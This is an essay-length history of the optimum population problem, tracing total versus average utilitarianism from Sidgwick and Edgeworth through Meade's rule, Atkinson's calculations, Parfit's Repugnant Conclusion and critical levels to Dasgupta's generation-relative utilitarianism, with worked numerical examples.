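# The Optimum Population Problem from Sidgwick and Meade to Dasgupta

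## Total or average happiness: Sidgwick, Edgeworth and the early economists, 1874 to 1936

The optimum population problem is the question of how many people there should be when a larger number leaves less for each. Land, machinery and other resources limit what a population can produce, so beyond some size each extra person lowers everyone else's share. But the extra person may also have a good life. Whether that gain can make up for the others' loss is a moral question, and economists cannot name a best population size without taking a view on it. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, put the question in its modern form in 1874. Francis Edgeworth applied calculus to it five years later, and the economists James Meade and Partha Dasgupta did most to develop the theory in the century after that.

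Well-being, which economists call utility, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. It is written u(c), where c is the consumption per head on which it depends. At the zero level (Sidgwick's "hedonistic zero"), a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. An optimum population is the number of people that maximizes a stated measure of value, given the available resources. Two measures have dominated the subject. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being, which is N × u(c) if N people share equally. Average utilitarians want the highest well-being per person, which is u(c).

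Suppose an island can support 10 people at a well-being of 8 each, or 15 people at 6 each. Average well-being is higher with 10 people, but the total is higher with 15, at 90 against 80. Now suppose the zero level was set too low, and everyone's true score is 4 points lower. The average is still higher with 10 people, at 4 against 2, but now the total is too, at 40 against 30. So a total utilitarian, unlike an average utilitarian, has to know where the zero level lies, and this difference shaped much of the later history of the problem.

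### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the problem in less than two pages of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), in a chapter on what utilitarianism means. Utilitarians aim at the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain. Sidgwick asked whose pleasure and pain they should count, and he included animals. He thought the question was not fully answered even for human beings, because some of the people our actions affect do not exist yet.

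Sidgwick held first that, from a universal point of view, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever that person lives. A utilitarian should therefore care about posterity as much as about contemporaries, except to the extent that we know less about how our actions will affect people far in the future. The later text, the seventh edition of his *Methods of Ethics* (1907), adds another reason for doubt, that there may be no human beings left to affect. In both versions, he discounts future happiness only for uncertainty.

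We can influence how many people will live, and Sidgwick reasoned that if average happiness stays the same, utilitarians should want as many people as possible to enjoy it. This follows only if average happiness is positive, since adding people at a negative average would add misery. Sidgwick left this premise unstated in 1874 but had made it explicit by 1907, assuming that human life on average yields more pleasure than pain. His evidence was that most people, in most conditions, act as if death were among the worst of evils for themselves and those they love, and that criminal justice rests on a similar assumption.

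This is fairly weak evidence, because people may dread death for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant their lives are. It also concerns the average life, whereas the next step of the argument is about the lives that population growth would add, which might be among the poorest.

The next step is the one that mattered. Suppose that more people means less happiness on average. If the end is happiness on the whole, and each person's happiness counts only as part of that whole, then the happiness of the additional people goes on one side of the scale and the loss to everybody else goes on the other. Growth is worth having for as long as the first outweighs the second. Sidgwick concluded that population should grow to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. That point generally lies beyond the one where the average is highest,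 which he took to be the target of economists of the school of Thomas Malthus. (Malthus had argued in 1798 that higher living standards bring on population growth, which pushes wages back towards subsistence.)

Sidgwick admitted that his conclusion has "a certain air of absurdity" to common sense. He attributed this to the "show of exactness" in multiplying average happiness by the number of people, when everyone knows that such estimates are rough. He answered that rough reasoning goes better with the exact calculation in view as a model. Nothing in the passage suggests that he found the larger population itself hard to accept, or that he felt the unease about huge, barely happy populations that Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion would later provoke.

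One change of wording between editions has some bearing on how people use the passage now. In 1874 Sidgwick wrote of the point up to which population "ought to be allowed to increase", which sounds like a ceiling. In the later text he replaced "allowed" with "encouraged", which sounds like a policy of promoting births. Both this change and the explicit premise about average happiness probably came after 1877. *A Supplement to the First Edition of the Methods of Ethics* (1877), which collects the important alterations for the second edition, reprints this chapter's opening definition and some remarks on distribution but nothing on population.

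In both editions, Sidgwick also boasts that the point had "never been formally noticed". This is not quite right. William Paley, an Anglican clergyman and early utilitarian, had weighed numbers against comfort in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He held that ten people with the means of healthy subsistence enjoy more happiness between them than five people could in every luxury. He was comparing totals, since the smaller group has the higher average. But Paley did not ask where growth should stop. Sidgwick's original contribution was to treat total happiness as rising, peaking and then falling as the population grows.

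### Did Sidgwick lead utilitarians astray?

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that utilitarianism went wrong with this passage. The utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill favoured limiting population, and one of them, Francis Place, took legal risks in the 1820s to publish information about contraception. On Quiggin's reading, they counted the welfare of people now alive and of children who would actually be born, but not that of hypothetical extra people who might have added to the total. Sidgwick counted the hypothetical people too, and in Quiggin's view he asserted this authoritatively without really arguing for it.

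Quiggin and Sidgwick hardly disagree about the history, since Sidgwick wrote that many utilitarians had overlooked the question. But Quiggin's post dates the error to 1874 while quoting the later text, which has "encouraged" where the 1874 edition has "allowed". This matters for his criticism of pro-natalism, because the first edition gives less support to the pro-natalist reading. The charge that Sidgwick offers no argument is half fair. He argues from "happiness on the whole" to the product of numbers and average happiness, but in this passage he never defends his starting point, that a person's happiness matters as an element of a whole.

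Chris Bertram made the most damaging reply to Quiggin in the comments on the same day. He pointed out that there is no clear line between the children who will be born and the hypothetical ones, because who gets born depends on the policies and choices being judged. Quiggin answered with the case of a couple deciding whether to have another child. When they imagine having the child, they should give it the same weight as each other member of the family, but when they imagine not having it, they owe nothing to a child who will never exist. They then ask which family would be happier.

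This rule depends on what "happier" means, though it sounds humane and many parents probably do think along these lines. Suppose two parents have a well-being of 10 each, and a possible child would have 9 without affecting theirs. If the couple compare averages, they should not have the child, because it would bring the family down from 10 to 9.67, although nobody would be worse off. If they compare totals, the family goes from 20 to 29, which is Sidgwick's sum again. The average also takes hypothetical people into account, since a possible child with a well-being of 11 would raise it, and that would be a reason to have the child. To leave such people out altogether, Quiggin would need a third view, on which only effects on people who exist anyway matter, and then Bertram's difficulty returns.

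Quiggin gives a more general defence in the same discussion. He thinks the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms and unrestricted scope was a nineteenth-century ambition that ends in impossibility results, so a utilitarian may reasonably keep to public policy for a given community. That approach may work for a finance ministry dealing with a fixed population, but it helps much less with the optimum population problem, where the size of the community is what has to be decided. Bertram also disagrees with Sidgwick. He thinks Sidgwick followed the argument honestly to a conclusion that should make people give up utilitarianism.

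### Edgeworth's calculus

Sidgwick had told utilitarians what to maximise but had not worked out which conditions would produce the maximum. Edgeworth, then a barrister and later a leading economist, tried to do so in *The Hedonical Calculus*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1879 and reprinted in his book *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. He sought the distribution of means (chiefly wealth for consumption), the distribution of labour, and the quality and number of the population that would together produce the greatest possible happiness. He defined this as a triple integral over the number of people, the duration of their enjoyment and its degree. His unit was the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can notice, and he counted every such increment as equal, whoever felt it.

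Edgeworth needed assumptions for each unknown. He assumed that extra means bring less and less extra pleasure, that extra work brings more and more extra fatigue, and that total means grow with population but at a decreasing rate, which is the Malthusian premise. His more contentious assumptions concern what he called capacity for happiness, the pleasure a person gets from given means. He supposed that people differ in this capacity, that children tend to resemble their parents in it, that it goes along with capacity for work, and that both capacities rise with "evolution".

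If people have equal capacities, the result is that they should receive equal means and do equal work. If their capacities differ, those more capable of pleasure should receive more means, and those more capable of work should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than the rest.

On numbers, the result that follows from the Malthusian premise is only that population should be limited, and Edgeworth remarks that the limit need not be the one Malthus had in mind. He gets further with a special case. Imagine an island where nature supplies a fixed quantity of goods and nobody can add to it. Some people may emigrate, for the benefit of those who stay. Who should go? Each person who stays enjoys a happiness of F and uses up means of y. Had that person left, the others would have shared y among themselves, and would have gained y times the pleasure that one more unit of means brings.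 Call that extra pleasure per unit F'. People should stay as long as F is greater than y × F', and the last person who should stay is the one for whom

F = y × F'.

Since y and F' are both positive, F must be positive too. Edgeworth had thus shown that in this case the worst-off people in the best population are some way above the zero level. His formula is a special case of the rule Meade would work out in 1955, in which extra people add no output. When extra people do add output, Edgeworth found that the least favoured class has positive happiness if the last person adds less to output than that person's share. If the two amounts are equal, the class's happiness is zero. If the last person adds more, the class may be below zero even when total happiness is at its greatest, because people who add more than they consume can raise the total by their work for others even when their own lives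 are bad.

Edgeworth concluded from the assumptions about capacity that, for the next generation, if the classes need not multiply equally, sections of society above a certain degree of capacity should have as many children as possible and sections below it should have none. He extended this to all later generations by also assuming that replacing parents with an equal number of people of higher capacity is beneficial for all time. He acknowledged that rules so abstract would need changing in practice, that a ban on having children would itself reduce happiness, and that nobody should sacrifice the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty and political security. As mitigations, he mentioned celibate monasteries, an idea he took from Francis Galton, and emigration to some unprogressive country.

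William Stanley Jevons, one of the few economists of the day who knew enough mathematics to follow the argument, read it the same way. In his *Review of Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he takes the result to be that people above a set capacity should have as many children as possible and those below it none. He adds the caveat "if we gather it rightly" and calls the book one of the most difficult he ever came across. He does not object to the result, but remarks drily that the poorhouses had enforced the rule against children for those below it since 1834, and that outside them the official returns of births would probably look rather different from Edgeworth's curves.

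The total criterion does not lead to this proposal without the further idea that people can be ranked by a heritable capacity for happiness. If everyone has the same capacity, there are no sections to sort, and the question of numbers is again the one Sidgwick asked. Edgeworth had no measurements of this capacity. He concedes that some applications depend on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences, and then uses such differences to explain the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. A reader can reject that part of the article and still accept the part about the island.

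### The economists choose income per head

Over the next half-century, most economists who wrote about an optimum population adopted the target that Sidgwick had ascribed to the school of Malthus and made it explicit, rather than following Sidgwick or Edgeworth. Edwin Cannan in England, from 1888, and Knut Wicksell in Sweden both meant the population that gives the largest output per head at a particular time, with the stock of capital and the state of knowledge held fixed. Adding people would raise output per head until the population reached that size, after which diminishing returns would lower it.

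Wicksell cared about the question more than most. He blamed poverty on population growth and proposed early marriage and contraception as the remedy. According to the *Introduction to Knut Wicksell's "The Theory of Population, its Composition and Changes"*, he thought any standard textbook of political economy should begin with population, as the first Swedish edition of his own *Lectures on Political Economy* did in 1901. Later editions omitted the chapter, which was republished in 1910.

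Income per head appealed to economists for two reasons, though neither shows that the average is the right thing to maximise. By the end of the nineteenth century, contraception had made family size, and with it the standard of living, seem like something people could choose, and reformers wanted a high standard of living. Income per head was also easier to work with, because an economist needs only figures for output and population to find its peak, whereas a total utilitarian also needs to know how well-being varies with income and where the zero level lies.

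Meade (1936), then a young fellow of Hertford College, Oxford, at least gave readers a choice. *An Introduction to Economic Analysis and Policy* defines the optimum population as either the one with the greatest total satisfaction or the one with the greatest satisfaction per head. Meade chooses the second, saying only that in his opinion it is the proper definition, and leaves any reader who prefers the first to "modify the argument appropriately". In a footnote he allows that an increase in the number of human souls may have a value of its own, outside economics.

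On the per-head definition, Meade explains, a population can be too small or too large. When it is very small, one person has to bake, sew and build, and railways and printing presses stand half idle. With more people, workers can specialise and use the equipment fully, so output per head rises. But each newcomer also leaves the others with less land and capital to work with, and eventually this loss outweighs the gain. Meade sees no reason to expect families to stop at the right point on their own, because parents' motives are obscure and mostly not economic.

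The numbers below are from Meade's illustration, except those in the last column. The marginal product of labour is the output that the latest person adds when land and capital are fixed.

| Population | Output per head | Total output | Marginal product | Total well-being, if u = ln(output per head / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 891 | 123 | 6.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 109 | 6.93 |
| 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 7.62 |
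| 12 | 99 | 1,188 | 88 | 8.20 |
| 13 | 96 | 1,248 | 60 | 8.48 |
| 14 | 91 | 1,274 | 26 | 8.38 |

Meade's optimum is 10 or 11 people, where output per head peaks. He compares output per head to a cricketer's batting average, which rises after an innings better than the average so far and falls after a worse one. The population is too small while the newest worker adds more than the existing output per head, and too large once the newest worker adds less. From this Meade derives a test in which every worker is paid the marginal product. With 11 people, the wage is 100 and total wages are 1,100, which is the entire output. If paying the marginal product would leave some output over, as it would with 12 or more people, the population is too large.

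Under this test, wages at Meade's optimum leave nothing for the owners of land and capital. Some industries would run at a loss if they paid such wages, so Meade concludes that the state would have to own all property and use the profits of some industries to cover the losses of others. He also calls optimum population the problem furthest from practical politics, because a government would have to control the size of the population to act on it.

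Using the other definition, as he invited readers to do, requires a formula for well-being. For illustration, the last column uses ln(output per head / 50), where ln is the natural logarithm. Everyone is assumed to get an equal share of output and consume all of it. A person who consumes 50 then has zero well-being, and each additional unit of consumption adds less well-being than the one before.

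Total well-being is largest at 13 people. The 13th person adds 60 to output and consumes 96, and the other twelve give up 3 each to cover the missing 36. The newcomer gains 0.65 in well-being and the twelve together lose 0.37, so the total rises. The 14th person adds only 26 to output and consumes 91, so the other thirteen give up 5 each. They lose 0.70 in well-being between them and the newcomer gains 0.60, so the total falls, although total output is still rising. Sidgwick described the same weighing in words. It gives a population two or three people larger than Meade's, with output per head 4 per cent lower.

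How much larger depends on the zero level, the consumption at which a life becomes worth living. If the zero level is 75, the total peaks at 12 people. If it is 90, the total peaks at 11, where the two criteria agree. If it is 20, the total is still rising at 14, the last population in Meade's figures. Meade's own optimum is 10 or 11 in every case because it doesn't depend on the zero level. By 1955 he had adopted the total as his criterion instead.

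## Meade's rule, Dasgupta's first model and the Repugnant Conclusion, 1955 to 2005

In *Trade and Welfare* (1955), Meade took up optimum population again, together with the question of how much a society should save, and this time he wanted the largest total well-being. Pitchford (1989), in *Economic Interdependence and Optimum Population*, reports that Meade found reasons there to abandon individual welfare, or "per caput" utility, as the criterion. Calculating total well-being requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which the welfare economics of the day tried to avoid. According to Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, Meade had drafted most of *Trade and Welfare* without such comparisons, but the conclusions were so negative that he went back to making them openly.

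An economist might understandably give up the average. For example, two islands might have equal numbers of people and never trade or meet. If life is worth 10 to each person on the first and 8 to each person on the second, the average is 9. It would rise to 10 if nobody had ever lived on the second island, although the people there have good lives and make nobody on the first worse off.

The philosopher John Broome thinks the average principle appeals to economists because they want to make people better off and see no value in having more people. But as he points out in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), the principle favors adding people who are better off than average, so it doesn't express the intuition that makes it attractive.

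Maximising the average can also imply absurd population sizes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) note in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* that if people share a fixed amount of goods equally, the average is highest with a single person. Meade's 1936 figures avoided this result only because output per head rose with population at first, as workers specialised.

### The Sidgwick-Meade rule

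Let F(N) be what N people produce with the land and capital they have. If they share it equally, each consumes c = F(N)/N, and total well-being is N × u(F(N)/N). One more person changes this total in two ways. The newcomer's own well-being, u(c), goes in. But the newcomer also consumes c while adding only the marginal product of labour, F'(N), to output, so the others must give up c − F'(N) between them. Each unit they give up costs u'(c), the well-being that one more unit of consumption brings. The total therefore changes by

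u(c) − u'(c) × (c − F'(N)).

While this is positive, more people are better. The total is greatest where it reaches zero:

u(c) = u'(c) × (c − F'(N)).

Dasgupta, Meade's son-in-law, later named this the Sidgwick-Meade rule. It balances the new person's well-being against what the others lose by going without whatever that person consumes beyond what they produce. Setting F'(N) to zero gives Edgeworth's condition for the island.

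The average rule, F'(N) = c, is simpler and expresses Meade's test of 1936 in symbols. It does not include the newcomer's well-being. At that point an extra person leaves the others no worse off, so a total utilitarian would go on adding people as long as their lives were above the zero level.

The two tests are easy to mix up. Meade led an economic mission to Mauritius around 1960, when the island's population was 614,000 and growing by 3 per cent a year, and unemployment was 15 per cent. In *James Edward Meade*, Reisman (2018) quotes the 1936 test to explain why Meade thought the island had too many people, but that test belongs to a criterion Meade had since given up. Under the total rule, a low marginal product does not by itself show overpopulation, because it also matters how good the extra lives are. Meade seems to have thought that the choice of criterion made little practical difference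 in such places. In 1966 he said that in many parts of the world people would agree the optimum had been exceeded, "however we might define" it.

### From the rule to dollars a day

In *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, Atkinson (2012) applied the rule numerically. He took well-being to be ln(c/1.25), where c is consumption in dollars a day. The logarithm came from the United Nations' original Human Development Index, and $1.25 was the UN's line for extreme poverty. The formula assigns zero well-being to life on $1.25 a day, making it neither good nor bad. This is a strong assumption, and Atkinson says that others set the zero at a different level of consumption.

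Suppose first that total consumption is fixed, so extra people add nothing to it. If well-being is logarithmic in consumption, u'(c) is 1/c and the right-hand side of the rule is 1. Well-being at the optimum is therefore 1, which means consumption of $1.25 × e, or about $3.40 a day. Average world consumption was more than seven times that when Atkinson wrote, so on these assumptions the best population was more than seven times the actual 7 billion, or about 50 billion.

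If an extra person produces half of what each person consumes, the right-hand side falls to one half and optimal consumption drops to about $2.06 a day. The effect on population is far larger than the fall in consumption suggests. If output rises with the square root of population, which keeps the marginal product at half of output per head, the optimal population is more than 130 times that of Atkinson's day. This shows how much depends on the production side of the rule, but it is not a forecast, because the square-root relation would have to hold far outside anything people have experienced.

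The marginal product also has to include effects beyond a person's daily work. An extra person needs schools and roads and may damage the environment, which lowers their net contribution, but they may also have useful ideas, which would raise it. Atkinson found the evidence too thin to say how large the gain from ideas is. He also argued that people who expect machines to take over most work should favour a smaller population, because extra workers would then add little.

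All of this assumes equal shares, which Meade had supposed taxes and transfers would bring about. Atkinson asked what happens if they don't. Suppose that half the population consumes 50 per cent more than the mean and half consumes 50 per cent less, whatever the population's size. With the logarithmic formula, average well-being is 0.14 lower than it would be under equality, while each person added, in the same proportions, still reduces the others' total well-being by 1. Mean consumption at the optimum rises from $3.40 to $3.92, and the best population is 13 per cent smaller. Atkinson shows that a quadratic formula reverses the direction of these changes.

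Someone who cares about equality may want to give extra weight to the well-being of the badly off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. If everyone has an equal share, this weighting makes the optimum population larger. Two people with a well-being of 1 now count as much as one person with 4, so adding people can more easily make up for lower well-being per person. In Atkinson's fixed-consumption example, optimum consumption per person falls from $3.40 to $2.06. Dasgupta, who proved the general result, said he had long known it and still found it puzzling.

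### Dasgupta's curve

Dasgupta came to the subject as a student of economic growth. *Population, growth and non-transferable capital* (1969) was his Cambridge thesis, and in the same year he published *On the Concept of Optimum Population*, in which a planner chooses population and saving together. The two choices depend on each other because today's saving becomes capital for later generations, and the size of those generations determines how much capital each person has to work with.

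As Atkinson reports, Dasgupta used the formula

u(c) = B − c^(−s)

both in 1969 and in a 2005 essay, *Regarding Optimum Population*. B is a ceiling that well-being approaches as consumption grows without limit. The number s governs how sharply the curve bends. When s is large, well-being climbs steeply at low consumption and then hardly rises at all.

With total consumption fixed, the rule requires B − c^(−s) to equal s × c^(−s). Consumption per person at the optimum is then (1 + s)^(1/s) times the zero level. The table gives three cases, and its third column compares the optimum population with the number of people who could live exactly at the zero level.

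| s | Optimum consumption, as a multiple of the zero-level amount | Optimum population, as a share of the zero-level population | Well-being at the optimum, as a share of the ceiling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 58% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 79% | 91% |

As s grows, the best population moves towards the largest one that keeps lives from being bad. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, the economist Eric Maskin explains that if the curve bends sharply, consuming much more than the zero-level amount does little for each person but requires a much smaller population. He describes lives at the resulting optimum as good, but barely.

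That is true of their consumption, but the last column suggests more caution about their well-being. Whether it is "barely" above zero depends on what it is compared with. When s is 10, people at the optimum consume only 27 per cent more than the zero-level amount, yet they have 91 per cent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them. That well-being is tiny, however, compared with the misery of life on half the zero-level amount, which the same formula makes a thousand times worse than the best life is good.

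Maskin also doubts the two usual reasons for curving u, which are aversion to inequality and aversion to risk. He argues that aversion to inequality is a view about how to combine different people's well-being, and a total utilitarian has already chosen to add it up. As for aversion to risk, a person's attitude to gambles need not measure how well their life goes, and this problem involves no gambles. Maskin allows that well-being may be curved for some other reason, and it is hard to believe that a second loaf does a hungry person as much good as the first. Still, his point weakens any estimate of s based on people's behaviour towards risk.

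The curvature of the well-being function matters a great deal. Suppose each person's well-being were linear in consumption, c − z, where z is the consumption at which well-being is zero. If N people shared a fixed total consumption C, their total well-being would be C − zN. Every extra person would lower the total, so total utilitarians would want as few people as possible.

The optimum also depends on where the curve bends. Atkinson shows that for any population size, however small, some curve with a single kink makes that size the total optimum. Suppose that there is $500 billion a day to share, and that a person's well-being is zero at $10 a day, rises by 1 for each further dollar up to $50, and rises by only 0.2 for each dollar after that. Ten billion people at $50 have a total well-being of 400 billion. Twenty billion people at $25 have 300 billion, and 5 billion people at $100 have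 250 billion. So the total is greatest at $50, five times the zero-level amount, even though the curve bends abruptly. Dasgupta's formula gives an optimum at which people are poorer because its curve bends mostly near the zero level.

A total utilitarian can therefore favour a small, rich population. Atkinson's example gives no reason to think that real well-being has such a kink, but it shows that adding up well-being leads to the large, poor optimum only under particular formulas.

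### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different consequence from the total view. For any population A of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger imaginable population, Z, would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It follows because, however small the well-being of each person in Z, the total will exceed A's if Z is large enough.

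Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion differs from the economists' result that the best living standard can approach the zero level. Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death*, treats it as a version of that result, and Maskin gives the result itself Parfit's name. The economists ask how many people should share the available resources, while Parfit compares imaginable populations, and his population Z may have whatever resources it needs.

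A well-known argument for the conclusion reaches Z through a series of steps. Each step doubles the population and leaves everyone more than half as happy as before, so total happiness rises every time. Atkinson observes that the argument depends on the assumption that people remain "more than half as happy". The table below applies his formula to the steps, starting with ten billion people who share a fixed $200 billion a day.

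| Population | Consumption per head per day | Well-being per person | Total well-being (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $20.00 | 2.77 | 27.7 |
| 20 billion | $10.00 | 2.08 | 41.6 |
| 40 billion | $5.00 | 1.39 | 55.5 |
| 80 billion | $2.50 | 0.69 | 55.5 |
| 160 billion | $1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The total rises at first, but doubling the population from 40 to 80 billion leaves people half as happy, so the total stays the same, and the next doubling reduces it to zero. The optimum is about 59 billion people living on $3.40 a day. At $1.33 a day, just above the zero level, there would be enough for 150 billion people, but their total would be 9.7 billion, about a third of the original ten billion people's total. A total utilitarian therefore prefers A to the population of 150 billion here.

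But the same total utilitarian still has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. About 430 billion people at $1.33 a day would match the total in A, and a few more would exceed it. They would need almost three times the resources, which Parfit's comparison allows. Here a limit on resources makes Z infeasible, but no less good. If well-being is instead the square root of consumption, it reaches zero only when consumption does, and with fixed resources each doubling of the population raises total well-being by 41 per cent. A total utilitarian would then favour ever larger populations with ever less consumption per person, despite the limit on resources.

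Dasgupta replies to Parfit that once we have settled where the zero level lies, we should accept that a life at any standard above it is good. Maskin finds this logic unassailable. People who picture Z usually picture misery, but if life on $1.33 a day is miserable, the zero level should be raised. In Atkinson's fixed-consumption case, the optimum is always e times the zero-level amount, so a zero level of $5 a day would put the optimum at $13.59. Dasgupta also thinks that Sidgwick misinterpreted the zero level, which may explain why philosophers found it repugnant that the theory seemed to favor births so strongly.

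This reply addresses only one source of the repugnance. A critic can agree that every life in Z is good for the person who lives it and still deny that any number of such lives makes up for the loss of excellent ones. Placing the zero correctly doesn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how to add up the value of different lives.

Some writers accept the conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that no plausible ranking of populations can avoid it, so theories should not be required to. In their view, philosophers have looked at too few instances. Average utilitarians prefer A to Z when each is the whole population. But suppose 100 people with a well-being of −10 already exist. Adding ten people at 10 each brings the average to −8.2, while adding a thousand people at 0.1 each brings it to −0.8, so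 the average view now favours the thousand barely good lives. This counts against the average view, though someone who rejects Parfit's original ranking may reasonably reject this one too.

### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a different way out in 1984. Under critical-level utilitarianism, a new life adds value only by the amount its well-being exceeds a fixed positive level, a. The best population maximizes N × (u(c) − a), and the rule becomes

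u(c) = a + u'(c) × (c − F'(N)).

This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion because each additional life just above zero now makes a population worse. Blackorby and colleagues note that a higher critical level always means a smaller optimum population.

In Atkinson's fixed-consumption example, the optimum rises from $3.40 a day to $3.40 × e^a. He gives the factor as 1 + a, which is close only when a is small. If a is 1, new lives begin to add value at $3.40 a day and the optimum is $9.24. The world of his day already had too many people only if the critical level is set at or above the well-being of someone living on about $8.75 a day, seven times the poverty line he used for zero well-being.

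The main objection is that, according to the theory, a person whose well-being is above zero but below a makes the world worse by existing, even though they are glad to be alive and may harm nobody. The theory can also rank creating one person in misery above creating ten whose lives are worth living. If the critical level is 5, adding ten people with a well-being of 3 each lowers the value of the outcome by 20, while adding one person with a well-being of −10 lowers it by only 15. Philosophers call this implication the Sadistic Conclusion, and many of them find it harder to accept than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

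Maskin sees a limited use for a critical level when a parent is choosing the population. Parents want their children's lives to be very good, he says, and may have children only if they expect that. But even if parents use this standard to decide, it does not follow that a child whose life falls short of it makes the world worse. Dasgupta did not favour critical levels either. His later remedy, generation-relative utilitarianism, lets people now alive give possible future people less weight than themselves.

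## Dasgupta's later theory: the living generation's view and a finite biosphere, 1988 to 2026

The Sidgwick-Meade rule assumes that possible populations of every size can be placed in a single ranking from worst to best. By the late 1980s Dasgupta had come to doubt this. His *Lives and well-being* (1988) starts from the point that non-existence is not a state. A person whose income falls is worse off than before, but someone who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero. Dasgupta argued that choosing how many people will live is therefore a different kind of problem from the one welfare economics usually deals with, where the number is the same in every outcome. He thought we should not expect an overall ethical ordering when the number can vary.

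A small example shows how an ordering can fail. In outcome A, Ann lives alone with a well-being of 12. In B, Ann still has 12 and a second person, Ben, has 2. In C, they have 7.5 each. Suppose the well-being of a person who does not exist yet counts for half. Then B is better than A, because Ben adds 1 and Ann's well-being is unchanged. Once both are alive and count equally, C is better than B, by 15 to 14. But before Ben exists, A is better than C, by 12 to 11.25. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so none is best.

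A total utilitarian escapes the circle by counting Ben fully from the start, which makes C the best. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, objected that both total and average utilitarianism rely on a defective concept of personhood. Contract theories, which derive moral rules from what people could agree to, were little help either, because potential people cannot be parties to a contract.

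*Birth and Death*, which Dasgupta wrote in 2016 and made the centrepiece of *Time and the Generations* (2019), uses the story of Sleeping Beauty to discuss personhood. Dasgupta compares parents' decision whether to revive an unconscious daughter with the decision whether to have a daughter at all. If both girls would have equally good lives and place the same burden on the family, reviving one would add as much to total well-being as having the other. Yet most people would think that the parents owe something to the daughter they have that they do not owe to one they might conceive.

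### The choice facing people already alive

"Genesis Problem" is Dasgupta's name for the question that Sidgwick and Meade had asked, and that he had asked himself in his 1969 article. In it, an outside observer looks at an empty world and decides how many people it should contain. Maskin suggests thinking of the observer as God the Father. But in real decisions about population, N0 people are already alive, and they decide how many more, N1, to create.

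The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had argued that people may, within limits, give their own interests more weight than those of others. Dasgupta applied a mild version of this to births. Under generation-relative utilitarianism, the living choose N1 to maximise

N0 × u(c) + m × N1 × u(c),

where m is a number between 0 and 1. Total utilitarianism is the case in which m is 1. The lower weight applies only while a person's existence is still undecided. Once the new people are born they have the same standing as everybody else, and the living know in advance that they will want to share equally with them. This is why c is the same in both terms. It also removes outcome B from the example, since Ann would not keep 12 and leave Ben with 2. She has to choose between A and C, and she may choose A.

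To see how much the weight matters, suppose five people share a fixed total consumption of 44.8 with any people they create. Each person's well-being is ln(c), where c is their consumption, so well-being is zero when consumption is 1.

| New people | Consumption each | Value if m = 1 | Value if m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 10.96 | 10.96 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 12.99 | 11.14 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 15.00 | 11.25 |
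| 8 | 3.45 | 16.08 | 11.14 |
| 11.5 | 2.72 | 16.48 | 10.74 |

The best number of new people is about 11.5 if their well-being gets full weight and five if it gets half weight. With half weight and five new people, one more person would have a well-being of 1.5, which counts as 0.75. Each of the ten others would give up about 0.1 to make room. This loss counts as 0.5 for the five living people and 0.25 for the five new people, so the total loss equals the gain.

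The five living people are just replacing themselves, but m would not have to fall far for them to have no children. If it falls below about 0.46, even the first newcomer is not worth the loss to them.

"Optimum" may also be the wrong word for the result. Scheffler's principle permits people to fall short of the best outcome when achieving it would demand too much of them. If Dasgupta's argument works in the same way, it shows only that the living are permitted to stop at five children, not that a world with five is better than a world with eleven.

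### Is the theory coherent?

Critics have suggested that generation-relative utilitarianism is incoherent because it does not give a single ranking of outcomes. Dasgupta replies that it would be incoherent only if we had to evaluate outcomes "from nowhere". In his theory, people always judge from some actual state of affairs, and their ranking depends on which one. Ann, alone in A, ranks B first, A second and C third, which is consistent. The circle appears only when someone combines her ranking with the one she and Ben would share later.

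I think this answers the logical charge, but a practical difficulty is left over.

If the same five people have their children one at a time, and each child counts fully once born, they will want no more after the second, even though they planned on five, because there are now seven people whose losses count in full. This problem does not arise in Dasgupta's model, where the living choose the total number of children in a single decision, but few families decide that way.

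Something similar can happen between generations. Dasgupta holds that people now alive should choose only the size of the next generation and leave later numbers to later people. He treats the whole sequence as a game in which each generation does the best it can, taking the others' choices as given. Maskin agrees about who should choose, but he objects to taking later choices as given, because if this generation had more children, the next would face different circumstances and would probably choose differently. He recommends the solution called subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each generation foresees how later ones would respond to whatever it does.

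Maskin's other proposal, which he offers for comparison and does not endorse, is to let individuals, rather than a whole generation, favour themselves. Each person would give full weight to their own well-being and a lower weight to everyone else's, living or not. In the example, if everyone else counts for half, the best number of new people is between 10 and 11, at a consumption of 2.90 each, which is nearly the total utilitarian answer. A person who discounts the newcomers' gains also discounts the losses of the other four living people, and the two discounts roughly cancel. So the small population in Dasgupta's theory arises because the living count one another fully but discount the people they might create.

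Maskin adds that if each family decides for itself, and cares more about its own children than about other people's, population will be larger than if the generation decided together. Each family gives too little weight to the burden its children place on others.

### Families and the commons

Economists call such unaccounted-for effects on other people externalities. Dasgupta points out that they can keep a society in a pattern of childbearing that everyone would prefer to change, because no one has a reason to change alone.

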